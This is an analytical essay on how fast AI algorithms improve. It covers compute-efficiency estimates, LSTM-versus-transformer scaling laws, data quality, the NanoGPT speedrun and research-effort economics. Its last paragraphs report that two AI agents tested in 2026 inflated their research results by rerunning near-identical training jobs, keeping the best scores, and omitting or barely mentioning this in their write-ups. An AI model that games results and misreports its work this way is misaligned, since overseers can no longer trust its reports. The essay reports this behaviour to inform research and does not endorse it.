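Savings are also hard to measure when a system does something new. Hernandez and Brown could only start counting from AlexNet, because no earlier system had reached its accuracy. Their 44-fold figure therefore leaves out whatever AlexNet itself saved compared with scaling up earlier methods. They suggest that such savings could be a hundredfold or more. They roughly guess that scaling up an earlier game-playing system to the level of AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute. That guess is hard to test because nobody will run the experiment.

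Reasoning models are the most serious gap in these measurements for current AI. They write out long chains of steps before answering, so part of their performance comes from compute used at inference. Ho and colleagues excluded post-training, and loss on ordinary text wouldn't show the benefit anyway. Estimates based on test scores include it but count only training compute. If a model scores higher because it writes out ten times as many steps, these estimates treat the whole improvement as a training gain. Developers also publish too little about their post-training compute to correct this.

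Price data includes the cost of the extra compute models use to reason through an answer. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found that scores on GPQA Diamond rose only about half as fast when they held the cost of running the test constant. The rest of the improvement came with more expensive inference. It didn't save money, but it can still be a real advance, because older models couldn't have made good use of the extra compute.

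Most of the fitted trends also assume that a new algorithm helps by the same factor at every scale. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is There "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, checked whether extra compute had become more useful over time, as it would have if newer algorithms worked better in larger models. Their estimates all pointed that way, but none was statistically significant. Experiments that retrain old architectures at several sizes test the assumption better, and they show that it fails for a few methods.

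### Results, not money

These rates measure how much less compute developers need, whatever the reason, and not how much anyone spent on research. Most of them include gains from better data, and can include gains from running an older method at a larger scale. A lab can get the full gain from a rival's published optimiser at almost no research cost, while $1 billion spent on ideas that fail adds nothing to the measured rate.

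A yearly factor can indicate what an improvement is worth. If better algorithms cut the compute for a $500 million training run to a third, they save $333 million on that run, and more if the lab uses them again. A lab should be willing to pay up to that much for them, but it could have paid far less. The published experiments behind the transformer would cost around $65 at DeepSeek-V3's cost per operation. This figure excludes salaries, failed attempts and the much higher price of computing in 2017, but even a thousand times that amount would be tiny compared with the value of a 61-fold gain.

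## A few large advances or many small ones

If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by an average of threefold a year, the cause could be dozens of small improvements a year or one enormous improvement a decade, and the average doesn't show which. A lab that expects small improvements should run many inexpensive tests, but one that expects rare, large improvements has more reason to fund unusual ideas for years.

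Gundlach and colleagues looked for the specific improvements behind the best-known estimate of algorithmic progress, a 22,000-fold gain in compute efficiency for language models between 2012 and 2023. They rebuilt older methods and measured how much compute the newer ones saved. Most of the improvements they tested saved little. Two large ones, the transformer and a better balance between model size and data, account for most of the gain they could explain.

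### One component at a time

One study began with a small modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters. It swapped one component at a time for an alternative, usually an older one, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

| Component | Newer version | Older version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the model rescales its signals | Before each layer | After each layer | 1.87 |
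| Optimiser | AdamW | SGD, a simpler rule | 1.67 |
| How the model marks a token's position | Rotary | Sinusoidal | 1.44 |
| Function applied inside each layer | SwiGLU | GeLU | 1.17 |
| How the model rescales its signals | RMSNorm | Layer normalisation | 1.09 |
| How the learning rate falls during training | Cosine | Earlier schedules | Under 1.05 |

None of these changes halves the compute. Gundlach and colleagues also found that papers introducing a method usually report larger gains than later comparisons do, so adding up published claims would exaggerate progress.

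The gains also overlapped. When the researchers reverted four components at once, they measured a 1.33-fold difference, compared with the 3.55-fold difference predicted by multiplying the separate results. For the whole set of changes, including the switch from an older design to transformers, the predicted gain was 21.7-fold and the measured gain was 7.9-fold. They attribute the gap to components being suited to the models around them. A Model T engine would do worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so swapping one part at a time exaggerates how much that part has improved.

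The size of this effect is uncertain. The 1.33 comes from curves fitted to many runs. Individual training runs give 2.7, which is much closer to the prediction, but for the whole set they give 5.9, which is further from it.

Another small experiment found hardly any overlap between gains. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues added layer normalisation, rotary positions and FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention, to a model with about 50 million parameters. Multiplying the separate gains predicts a combined gain of 3.65 times, and the measured gain was 3.48. In a model with about 110 million parameters, the prediction was 1.92 and the result 1.80. Overlap matters to the case that small improvements drive progress, because a hundred independent gains of 5% would compound to a factor of 131, but overlapping ones could add up to very little.

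Even a generous total for small models is 76, 290 times smaller than 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues got 76 by multiplying their 7.9 by other papers' estimates for three things they hadn't tested: 3 for better data, 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens, and 2 for mixture-of-experts, which sends each token through only a few of a model's many sub-networks.

### From LSTMs to transformers

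Gundlach and colleagues explain most of the gap by the size of the models. Before transformers, the leading language models were LSTMs, short for long short-term memory. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and updates a memory of fixed size:

*c*ₜ = *f*ₜ*c*ₜ₋₁ + *i*ₜ*g*ₜ

Here *c*ₜ is the memory after token *t*, and *g*ₜ is new information from that token. The network also computes *f*ₜ and *i*ₜ, which lie between 0 and 1 and set how much old memory to keep and how much new information to add. All the information the network keeps about earlier text has to fit into that memory. The network must also finish one token before starting the next, so it makes poor use of chips that can do thousands of calculations at once. A transformer can use any earlier token directly, and in training it processes all the tokens in parallel.

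Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds of model at many sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters for the transformers, and fitted a scaling law to each:

*loss* − 1.9 = *AC*^(−*α*)

| Model | *A* | *α* |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Transformer with older components | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

The two transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the newer components help by about the same factor at every size. The LSTM's exponent is clearly lower, so it falls further behind as compute grows. Setting the first two curves equal gives the factor by which an LSTM would need more compute to match a transformer trained with *C*:

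*gain* = (39.7/74.9)^(1/0.067) × *C*^(0.089/0.067 − 1) ≈ 0.00008 × *C*^0.33

The gain is about 14 for a transformer trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP and about 1,300 at 10²² FLOP, so it roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. An improvement whose gain changes with compute is called scale-dependent.

The other large advance, Hoffmann and colleagues' correction to Kaplan's advice on model size and data, also depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the benefit from Hoffmann's formula without training any models. The gain is only 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, but it rises to 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and about 18 at 10²⁴. These figures are approximate because they rely on the formula's original constants, which Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected.

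For 2023, when they put the compute of a leading model at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the gains since 2012 break down as follows:

| Advance | Gain | Logarithm (base 10) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply. If two inventions each halve the compute needed, together they cut it to a quarter. Each deserves half the credit, and logarithms give that result because the logarithm of 2 is half the logarithm of 4. The first two rows add up to 3.12 of the 3.53, or 88%. The transformer's gain here is 352 rather than about 1,300 because the first row is calculated as if developers still followed Kaplan's advice, and the second row adds the benefit of dropping it.

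The "everything else" row is about what one gets by combining the 1.33-fold gain from newer components with the twofold gain from mixture-of-experts.

The total works out to a factor of 2.1 a year. It is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and small improvements that nobody counted could fill that gap, since it would take only 38 independent gains of 5%. Even then, the two large advances would make up 72% of the whole. (People often quote a total of 6,930 from the paper's abstract, but the detailed breakdown gives 3,360.)

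### How one invention can look like steady progress

Suppose researchers switch from LSTMs to transformers and then invent nothing else. The compute for their largest model grows tenfold every 18 months, and the gain over LSTMs doubles with each tenfold increase. A trend fitted to these models will show smooth exponential progress in algorithms, even though the researchers changed algorithms only once, at the start, and all the later growth in the gain came from scaling.

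Steven Byrnes thinks this is mostly what happened. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026), he argues that the estimate of a halving every eight months largely reflects developers getting more and more out of the transformer. Apart from the transformer and the rebalancing of data, he guesses that improvements to the core training algorithm have produced less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year. Byrnes says he has no experience of training language models, and he relies heavily on Gundlach and colleagues for this part of his argument, so this part isn't independent evidence for their result.

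The measured rate therefore depends on which older method serves as the reference. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by 63% a year. But they are always twice as efficient as ordinary "dense" transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, so the growth rate by that comparison is zero. For a lab that already uses transformers, the comparison with LSTMs is almost useless for measuring how fast its methods are improving.

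The zero depends on their assumption that mixture-of-experts always gives a twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two papers that found larger gains. One found a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP, and in both the gain grew with compute. The two estimates are inconsistent, but if either is roughly right, mixture-of-experts is a third large advance and the "everything else" row is too small.

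Estimates based on test scores have the same problem. For their sixfold estimate, Ho, Denain and colleagues assume that better algorithms raise capability equally at every scale. They acknowledge that better algorithms might instead make each extra unit of compute more useful, but they left that question to later work.

### Testing the extrapolation

The 88% figure depends on extrapolating far beyond small experiments. The final experiments took three days on eight chips of an old type. As Anson Ho points out in his newsletter for Epoch AI, the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so a comparison at 2023's compute extends the results by about five orders of magnitude. The LSTM curve has to be extrapolated even further, because an LSTM would need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the 2023 transformer, over 100 million times as much as the largest LSTM run used.

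The gain is also smaller when the comparison is reversed. If the LSTM gets 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and a transformer has to match it with less compute, the same curves give a gain of about 230 instead of 1,300.

Small errors in the exponents grow when extrapolated this far. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the transformer and LSTM exponents by 25% in either direction while keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed at its measured value. The total gain then ranged from 485 to 35,860. Without that constraint, the range was 17 to 2.16 million, which is too wide because it includes curves that contradict the experiments. The split between large and small advances is much less uncertain than the total. Even if the total is only 485 and the small improvements still contribute a factor of 2.6, the two large advances account for about 85% of the gain on a log scale.

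The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, and almost nobody has done the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues searched for good learning rates for both designs and tried LSTMs with two layers, which did worse than those with one. A well-tuned LSTM might still improve faster with scale than theirs did. But an earlier study of speech models, which they cite, also found that transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs.

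Researchers disagree about whether new architectures change exponents. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that general mechanisms determine the exponents of today's language models, so better designs and data only shift the curve by a constant factor. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) gives some reason to doubt exponents measured in small runs. In its measurements, loss falls steeply at small scale and more gradually at large scale, and exponents differ somewhat between optimisers in small runs but are almost identical in large ones. If architectures behave the same way, much of the growth in the transformer's advantage could be limited to small models.

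Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, report the opposite for architecture. They tested models that grow during training and found that the advantage over ordinary transformers increased with compute. Their 7.4-billion-parameter model used about a twentieth of the compute of a 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 model from 2020 and matched it on a set of standard tests. Some of that saving may come from six years of other improvements, including better data, but those alone wouldn't explain why the advantage over ordinary transformers grew. Liu and Gore accept that a different kind of model might have better exponents, so they could be right about ordinary transformers but wrong about LSTMs or designs like these.

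Sanderson and colleagues' comparison of two model sizes is only weak evidence that gains from new methods depend on scale. They expected methods that change attention to need a lot of compute to work well. Two such methods made training less efficient in the smaller model, with gains of 0.52 and 0.67, where 1 means no change. In the larger model they made almost no difference, at 0.96 and 0.93. But the combined gain from methods expected to work equally well at any size fell from 3.5 in the smaller model to 1.8 in the larger one. Both models were tiny by current standards, and two sizes are too few to show a trend.

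The breakdown stops in 2023, before reasoning models. These models need roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute for the same performance, which looks like another large advance. Forethought expects this benefit to grow with scale too, but found no conclusive evidence that it does.

Training a few large LSTMs would test the extrapolation directly and remove most of the guesswork. At DeepSeek-V3's cost per operation, a run of 10²² FLOP costs about $16,000. LSTMs use chips much less efficiently, but even at ten times that price, a few runs would cost less than a researcher's yearly pay.

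### Better data or better models

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that people credit algorithms with gains that come from data. He points out that Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, has almost the same architecture and training method as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better. He attributes nearly all of the difference to data. Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on huge numbers of synthetic math and coding problems that resemble the tests used to evaluate models.

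Labs spend heavily on data, which suggests they think it matters. Millidge estimates that Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply training data, each have revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from large AI labs. But comparing two finished models can't separate the effect of data quality from that of quantity, and Qwen3 was trained on much more data. As a better test, Millidge suggested training old and new recipes on old and new data with the same compute.

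In September 2026, researchers published an experiment much like this. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one open model recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and one public collection of text. The 2019 collection contained pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the 2025 one contained heavily filtered pages from the wider web. They trained models on combinations of recipe and collection with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, adjusted model size and learning rate, and tested the models on ten fairly easy sets of questions. Over the six years, better data raised compute efficiency 12.0-fold, or 51% a year, and better recipes raised it 3.7-fold, or 24% a year.

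The researchers found that data and recipe improvements were mostly independent, because adding a data effect and a recipe effect explained 88% of the variation in test scores. Their efficiency figures fit this less well. If the gains were fully independent, switching from the oldest recipe and data to the newest should give a 44-fold gain (12.0 × 3.7), but the measured gain was 57% a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Both findings can be true if the relationship between scores and compute isn't simple, but the two separate gains shouldn't be multiplied to estimate the combined gain.

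The researchers stress that the result may not hold for large models. A small model has little capacity, so training it on good text matters a lot, while a large one can take in plenty of mediocre text and still learn. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on the same text many times. Forethought cites a paper that found filtering helps less as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. Small runs also can't show some of the improvements in recipes, because many changes stop large runs from failing or let them use more chips. The researchers think such changes have been the main contribution of work on models.

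The choice of test affects the result too. The Pile, a collection rich in scientific papers, code and legal opinions, did worse than the 2019 data, probably because the test questions are about ordinary English prose. The researchers also left out synthetic data, all reinforcement learning and new text written by experts, which all matter more to labs now than in 2019.

The term "better data" can also cover better use of data. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Hans Gundlach notes that OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on the same text about ten times over, while recent replications train once on a larger body of text. He estimates that better data by itself gave a two- to fourfold gain over that period, and that the rest came from using a larger dataset and choosing its size well. Those choices are closer to scaling, or to the work of Hoffmann and colleagues, than to finding better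 text.

In a rough calculation, Byrnes gives data a large role in the falling cost of matching GPT-2. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and an open project called nanochat later matched its test scores for $73, a reduction by a factor of about 600. He suggests this could be the product of factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better algorithms, 2.5 from more efficient use of the chips and 8 from data. This split is a guess, meant to show that modest algorithmic gains are compatible with a large fall in cost.

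There is good evidence that data matters a lot for test scores, but only weak evidence that it has mattered more than algorithms in the largest models. Ho also argues for data in his newsletter, on the grounds that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and scale-dependent algorithms can't explain improvement when the scale hardly changes.

### Small gains in the NanoGPT speedrun

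The best record of gradual improvement comes from a public contest, the NanoGPT speedrun. Contestants train a small language model to a fixed loss on web text as fast as they can on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The dataset stays the same, but they can change the architecture, the optimiser and the code. Each record builds on the one before, and anyone can read how it worked. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) lists the early ones:

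| Record | Change | Minutes | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starting point | 45.0 | – |
| 2 | Tuned learning rate, rotary positions | 31.4 | 1.43 |
| 3 | The Muon optimiser | 24.9 | 1.26 |
| 4 | Improvements to Muon | 22.3 | 1.12 |
| 5 | Several changes to the architecture | 15.2 | 1.47 |
| 6 | Muon's extra work spread across chips | 13.1 | 1.16 |
| 7 | Newer version of the PyTorch software | 12.0 | 1.09 |
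| 8 | Separate parameters for input and output tokens | 10.8 | 1.11 |
| 9 | Extra connections between layers, other tweaks | 8.2 | 1.32 |
| 10 | Lower-precision numbers | 7.8 | 1.05 |

In one contest to speed up training, no single step made it more than 1.5 times faster, but together the steps made it 5.8 times faster. Muon sped up training less than tuning the learning rate and changing how the model marks positions did. Developers later adopted Muon for very large models, so the size of a gain there is a poor guide to how important an idea will be.

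By March 2026, 77 records had cut the time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. METR (2026) used an AI model to help classify each record by originality. Shallow changes, such as updating software, and moderate ones, such as adapting a known method, together gave about a 21-fold speedup, or 89% of the total on a log scale. Deep ideas and breakthroughs gave the rest. This classification is subjective, and a shallow change can rest on somebody else's hard work. One record gained 30% by switching to FlexAttention, sophisticated software that other people had written.

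Many early records only caught up with published research, so the later ones are better evidence about new improvements. In a second analysis, METR (2026) found that training time fell by 57% between record 19, in January 2025, and record 82, in April 2026, and that no single record contributed more than 8%. Those 63 improvements averaged about 1.3% each, and together they made training about twice as fast each year. Judging by interviews with two leading contributors and estimates by an AI model, each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work, and that figure didn't rise over the period.

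Progress can also resume after it seems to have stopped. The record fell by 20% in three months after staying near three minutes for the first half of 2025, when some observers thought the contest had run out of ideas. In *How the NanoGPT speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the contributor who made most of the changes behind this drop describes them as "pretty surface level" and recommends trying many ideas over searching for good ones. The contributor didn't work in AI and had been studying language models for six months in their spare time.

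However, some of these gains are useless outside the contest, because contestants can tune settings for its particular target loss and hardware. Gundlach found that the speedups were only slightly smaller in a model about 12 times larger, but even that model is tiny compared with commercial ones. The contest's founder has said that some of the tricks probably won't scale.

People inside the labs also describe many small gains. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in 2025 that every leading lab regularly finds improvements, often worth a factor of 1.2, sometimes 2 and occasionally 10. He guessed that they add up to about a fourfold gain a year, which eight independent 1.2-fold gains would be enough to produce. Byrnes doubts the total, because fourfold a year for seven years would be a factor of 16,000. He suspects that Amodei counts some work twice. A lab that buys more chips may lose efficiency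 and then recover it with clever programming. That can look like algorithmic progress, although it is already counted in the growth in compute. Some of Byrnes's commenters replied that Amodei may have meant only the current rate. Labs don't publish their small improvements, so outsiders can't check his estimate.

### Where the findings conflict

Gundlach and colleagues credit two advances with 88% of progress, while shallow and moderate ideas account for 89% of the speedrun. These results are compatible because the speedrun started with a transformer, seven years after the architecture was invented, and so leaves out the first large advance. It also keeps the model small, so it cannot show gains that appear only with more compute. Gundlach and colleagues also find slower progress at a fixed scale. Gundlach calculates that their results imply a factor of about 1.6 a year for models trained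 with 10¹⁸ FLOP, compared with 2.1 when compute grows.

The studies of data and of architecture also mostly measure different things. Gundlach and colleagues measure loss on a fixed collection of text. The September 2026 experiment used test questions, which a model answers better if its training data covered the relevant material. A co-author of the Gundlach paper made this point in reply to Millidge's essay, where readers had taken the paper's results as evidence about data. The 88% is a share of the progress in predicting text, which is only part of what has made AI models more useful.

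Some of the disagreements are real. Gundlach's two sources should agree about small models between 2019 and 2023, but they don't. The components tested in the paper predict a 2.85-fold gain for those years, while the speedrun suggests a 6.77-fold gain. He thinks some of the speedrun's gains are specific to the contest and the paper probably missed some real improvements. If those missed improvements explained the whole difference, small improvements would have contributed more than twice as much as the paper found.

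It is also unclear how fully small gains multiply when combined. Sanderson and colleagues found that the gains nearly multiply, while Gundlach and colleagues found that they don't, and both groups used very small models. Speedrun records avoid this problem because contestants test each change on top of all the earlier ones and keep it only if it still helps. The contest is therefore good evidence that small gains can accumulate for years, though only in a model of one size.

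The number of advances also depends on what counts as one. The original transformer included layer normalisation, which other researchers had published the year before and which had already made LSTMs faster to train. Gundlach and colleagues credit the whole 352-fold gain to a single advance, the switch from LSTMs to transformers, but some of it comes from smaller ideas that the transformer combined.

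## Whether new methods arrive at random and whether money buys them

People who say that AI breakthroughs are random may mean that nobody knows when the next useful method will turn up. They may mean that a researcher can't tell beforehand whether an idea will save 2% of the compute or half of it. Or they may mean that breakthroughs don't depend on effort, so labs would find just as many if they spent half as much on looking.

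Even if breakthroughs are hard to predict, spending more on research may still produce more of them. An oil company can't tell which well will strike oil or how much it will hold, but it still finds more oil by drilling more wells. Research budgets would be pointless only if breakthroughs arrived at the same rate regardless of effort.

### How lucky finds add up

Suppose a lab tests 100 ideas, and each has a 20% chance of giving a 1.1-fold gain in compute efficiency. On average 20 ideas work, and their gains multiply to 1.1²⁰, or 6.7-fold. Luck makes little difference to this total. About two times in three, between 17 and 24 ideas work and the total gain is 5- to 10-fold. The chance that none of them works is about one in five billion.

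Another lab puts all its effort into one idea that has a 20% chance of a 6.7-fold gain and an 80% chance of no gain.

That comparison is a little unfair, since one long shot has a lower expected gain than 100 small tests. Five long shots would produce one success on average, which matches the first lab's typical result. But all five would fail about a third of the time, and at least two would succeed about a quarter of the time, for a gain of 45-fold or more.

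The first lab's progress would still look erratic from year to year. If it spreads the 100 tests evenly over ten years, an average of two ideas work each year. None work in about one year in nine, and at least four work in about one year in eight. But a chart of the whole decade would look fairly smooth, so a smooth trend can come from individual discoveries that nobody could have predicted.

### Progress in six older fields

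Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, looked for patterns like this in fields with long records of measured performance.

| Field | Average progress |
|---|---|
| SAT solvers, which check whether a logical formula can be true | 5–15% a year |
| Chess programs | About 50 Elo rating points a year over four decades |
| Go programs | About one handicap stone a year over three decades |
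| Factoring large numbers | 5.5 more digits a year over two decades |
| Mixed integer programming, used for problems such as scheduling | Speed roughly doubled each year |
| Physics simulations | Better algorithms contributed about half of the improvement |

A chess program rated 50 points above its opponent scores about 57% against it on average, so a typical year's progress was noticeable but not dramatic. The chess, Go and factoring figures include gains from faster hardware, which accounted for roughly half of the progress in chess and Go. Grace also covered several kinds of machine learning, where the yearly gains in accuracy, measured in percentage points, were mostly shrinking.

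Yearly gains varied a lot but were rarely zero, and over several years progress in chess, Go and factoring was fairly steady, as it would be if it came from many small finds. But the averages hide uneven progress. Some new versions of the mixed integer software brought more than five times as much progress as others. Some SAT problems took almost as long to solve two years later, while others took a tiny fraction of the time.

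Grace warns that the averages are probably too high. People tend to write about fields where progress has been fast, and progress was much faster on SAT problems that researchers picked afterwards than on competition problems. The record also stops before modern language models. AI Impacts, a research project that keeps a summary of the findings, noted in 2017 that machine learning had generally sped up since.

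Across these fields, algorithms contributed 50–100% as much as hardware did. This may be a coincidence, but a plausible explanation is that faster chips let researchers test more ideas and make some old ideas practical for the first time. If that explains the pattern, spending on chips also improves algorithms, even if nobody intended it to.

The 2012 jump in image recognition came from combining an old idea with more computing and many small trials, though it looked sudden to outsiders. Grace quotes an email from Yann LeCun, who recalled that the AlexNet team had an error rate of 15% when everyone else had 25%. LeCun credited a well-established type of network, very efficient code for graphics chips, a large dataset and eight months of trying tricks and settings.

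### Hanson and Yudkowsky on lumps

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether AI progress would come in large jumps. Hanson expected most of it to come from modest improvements by many people, so no single project would get far ahead of the rest. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights could matter much more than all the small improvements. A small team with those insights might get far ahead of everyone else, especially once its AI could improve its own design.

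According to its announcement, *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released* (2013), MIRI published Grace's study partly to shed light on the economics of an "intelligence explosion", a runaway process in which AI systems build better AI systems. Grace explains that the size of the jumps affects how abrupt such a process would be and whether a small group could get ahead and stay there.

The steady curves in chess and Go support Hanson, while the transformer's large share of the gains in language models supports Yudkowsky, at least on how much one insight can contribute. But the transformer did not give its inventors the kind of lead Yudkowsky had in mind. Google published it, other labs copied it, and most of its advantage over older designs appeared gradually as models grew. Hanson could therefore be right that insights don't put one project far ahead of the others, even if he is wrong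 about their size.

Publication may have been essential to that outcome. The leading labs now keep most of their methods secret, so an advance as important as the transformer might give the lab that made it a longer lead today. But employees move between labs and take what they know with them, which limits how long such a secret could last.

### What published methods cost to find

A quarter of the 36 innovations that Barnett traced in the Llama and DeepSeek models took almost no computation to develop. Many of these were faster ways to do the same calculation, so their inventors didn't have to train a model to show that they worked.

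For the other innovations, the compute used in the original papers grew 2.53-fold a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38). Computing per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so spending on the experiments behind each new method nearly doubled annually. If the trend continues, the median such innovation in 2028 will take about 10²⁴ FLOP. That would cost about $1.6 million at DeepSeek-V3's cost per operation, which is still cheap for a large lab.

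This growth may have happened because researchers had more compute, rather than because good ideas now need more. A researcher with a thousand chips will usually run a larger test than one with eight, even if the smaller test would have been enough. Barnett points out that researchers could probably have used less. The largest training runs grew even faster over this period, by a factor of four to five a year, so the experiments behind published methods became smaller relative to the models that later used them.

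The cost of an experiment also says little about how valuable the method will be. For three of Barnett's innovations, Gundlach and colleagues later measured or estimated the gain:

| Method | FLOP in the original experiments | Later estimate of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW optimiser | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 1.67 |
| Transformer | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 352 |
| RMSNorm, a way to rescale signals | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 1.09 |

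The experiments behind RMSNorm used more than three times as much compute as those behind the transformer, for a gain of 9%. The gains aren't strictly comparable, since the transformer's is an extrapolation to a large model and the other two come from a tiny one, but the difference is far too large for this to matter much. No one could have predicted from the three experiment budgets alone which method would change the field most.

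### The missing failures

Barnett's figures cover only methods that worked well enough to be published and used by Meta or DeepSeek. Suppose 100 teams each spend $1 million on a different idea and five succeed. The five papers report $1 million each, but the field has spent $20 million per success.

Now suppose ideas get harder to find, and only two of the next 100 teams succeed, with every team spending $1 million. The two papers still report a cost of $1 million each, but the cost per success, counting the failures, has risen to $50 million. A record of published successes can therefore hide a large fall in research productivity. It can also hide duplication, because if three labs pay for the same discovery, usually only the first gets credit.

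Barnett acknowledges that the totals are a lower bound on the compute researchers used, and suggests interviewing them about their failed experiments. The totals also leave out closed labs and post-training methods. The choice of methods is biased too, because developers tend to cite their own colleagues. DeepSeek developed five of the 17 innovations Barnett found in DeepSeek-V3.

### The research equation

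Economists have a standard equation for how research effort turns into progress. Tadepalli applies it to AI:

d*A*/d*t* = *δR*^*λ* × *A*^(1−*β*)

- *A* is the level of technology, and d*A*/d*t* is how fast it rises.
- *R* is research effort.
- *δ* sets how productive research is overall.
- *λ*, which lies between 0 and 1, measures duplication. At 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed of progress. At lower values, some of the extra effort repeats work that others are already doing.
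- *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At 0, the same effort would raise *A* by the same percentage every year for ever.

The equation describes average progress, so it allows for luck in when individual finds occur and how large they are. If progress did not depend on effort, *λ* would be 0, because *R*⁰ is 1 however large *R* is.

Suppose *λ* is 0.7. If a lab doubles its research effort, it progresses 2^0.7, or about 1.62, times as fast. The rest of the extra effort is lost to duplication, for example when two teams unknowingly test the same optimiser.

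Suppose also that *β* is 1 and that technology is currently improving by 50% a year. With *β* at 1, every doubling of *A* halves the percentage growth that a given effort produces.

| Level of technology | Growth rate with the original effort | Effort needed to keep growing at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 2 | 25% | 2.7 |
| 4 | 12.5% | 7.2 |
| 8 | 6.3% | 19.5 |

After three doublings, ideas have become so much harder to find that the lab needs 8 times its original effort to maintain its rate of progress. Duplication raises that to 19.5 times.

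Some ideas work only once, so a lab that has already used them has to look for others. Tadepalli gives the examples of deleting duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and data.

### How uncertain the return to effort is

The equation is useful for estimating the return to effort, which is how many times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. In the example it is 0.7. Tadepalli estimates 1.07 for AI, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. At the estimate of 1.07, doubling cumulative research would make AI 2.1 times as efficient, with a range of 1.4 to 5.7 times across the interval.

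A return of 1 is an important threshold if AI systems take over AI research. Above it, each doubling of research effort makes the AI researchers efficient enough to more than supply the next doubling. Below it, progress slows unless labs add chips or people. The return was above 1 in just over half (56%) of Tadepalli's simulations. Tadepalli also lists studies of other data, with central estimates of 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models.

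Tadepalli gets 1.07 by dividing the growth rate of efficiency, about 2.5-fold a year, by the growth rate of research staff, about 2.4-fold a year, with both on a logarithmic scale. The paper lists several other values for each rate, and substituting them changes the answer a great deal:

| What the calculation uses | Return to effort |
|---|---|
| Tadepalli's main estimate | 1.07 |
| Efficiency gains from falling prices only | 1.36 |
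| Only efficiency gains that don't depend on scale | 0.10 |
| Experiment compute counted as effort, along with staff | 0.80 |
| Growth in research and engineering staff across the whole sector | 4.4 |

The value of 0.10 excludes the transformer's growing advantage, so it probably understates what research has achieved. The value of 4.4 is probably too high for a leading lab, because those labs have grown far faster than the sector. Choosing between 0.80 and 1.07 is hard because it depends on whether compute for experiments counts as research effort. Labs evidently think it does, given how much they spend on it.

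More basically, dividing one trend by another can't show that effort caused the progress. If new methods arrived at a steady rate whatever labs did, and labs hired more people every year, the calculation would still produce an ordinary return. It also can't distinguish duplication from ideas getting harder to find, because only the ratio of the two affects the result. The periods don't match either, since the staff figures start in late 2022, the price data starts in 2024, and most of the other efficiency data is older.

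The NanoGPT speedrun is better evidence because it links particular improvements to hours of work. The time needed for a 1% improvement didn't rise for more than a year. This suggests that effort does produce small improvements, and that they needn't quickly become harder to find. It can't show whether the same holds for an idea as large as the transformer.

### AI agents as researchers

AI agents offer another way to test whether money buys new methods, because a lab can add them without hiring anyone. If agents can invent methods, research effort could grow as fast as a lab can pay for chips. Several tests in 2026 measured how close agents are to doing this.

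Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a new post-training technique with 3,000 chip-hours each. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, compare the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol got 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after adjusting for its slower training, and it seems to have got even that by copying older methods. Owen's full report (2026), under the same title, puts Claude Fable 5 at 2%, which is no real improvement.

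Both models also made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores. Scores vary by chance, so if the standard deviation is one point, the best of ten identical runs will score about 1.5 points above the average even though the method hasn't improved. The models barely mentioned the repeats in their write-ups or left them out, so a researcher would have to check every claim, which takes up some of the time the agents are supposed to save.

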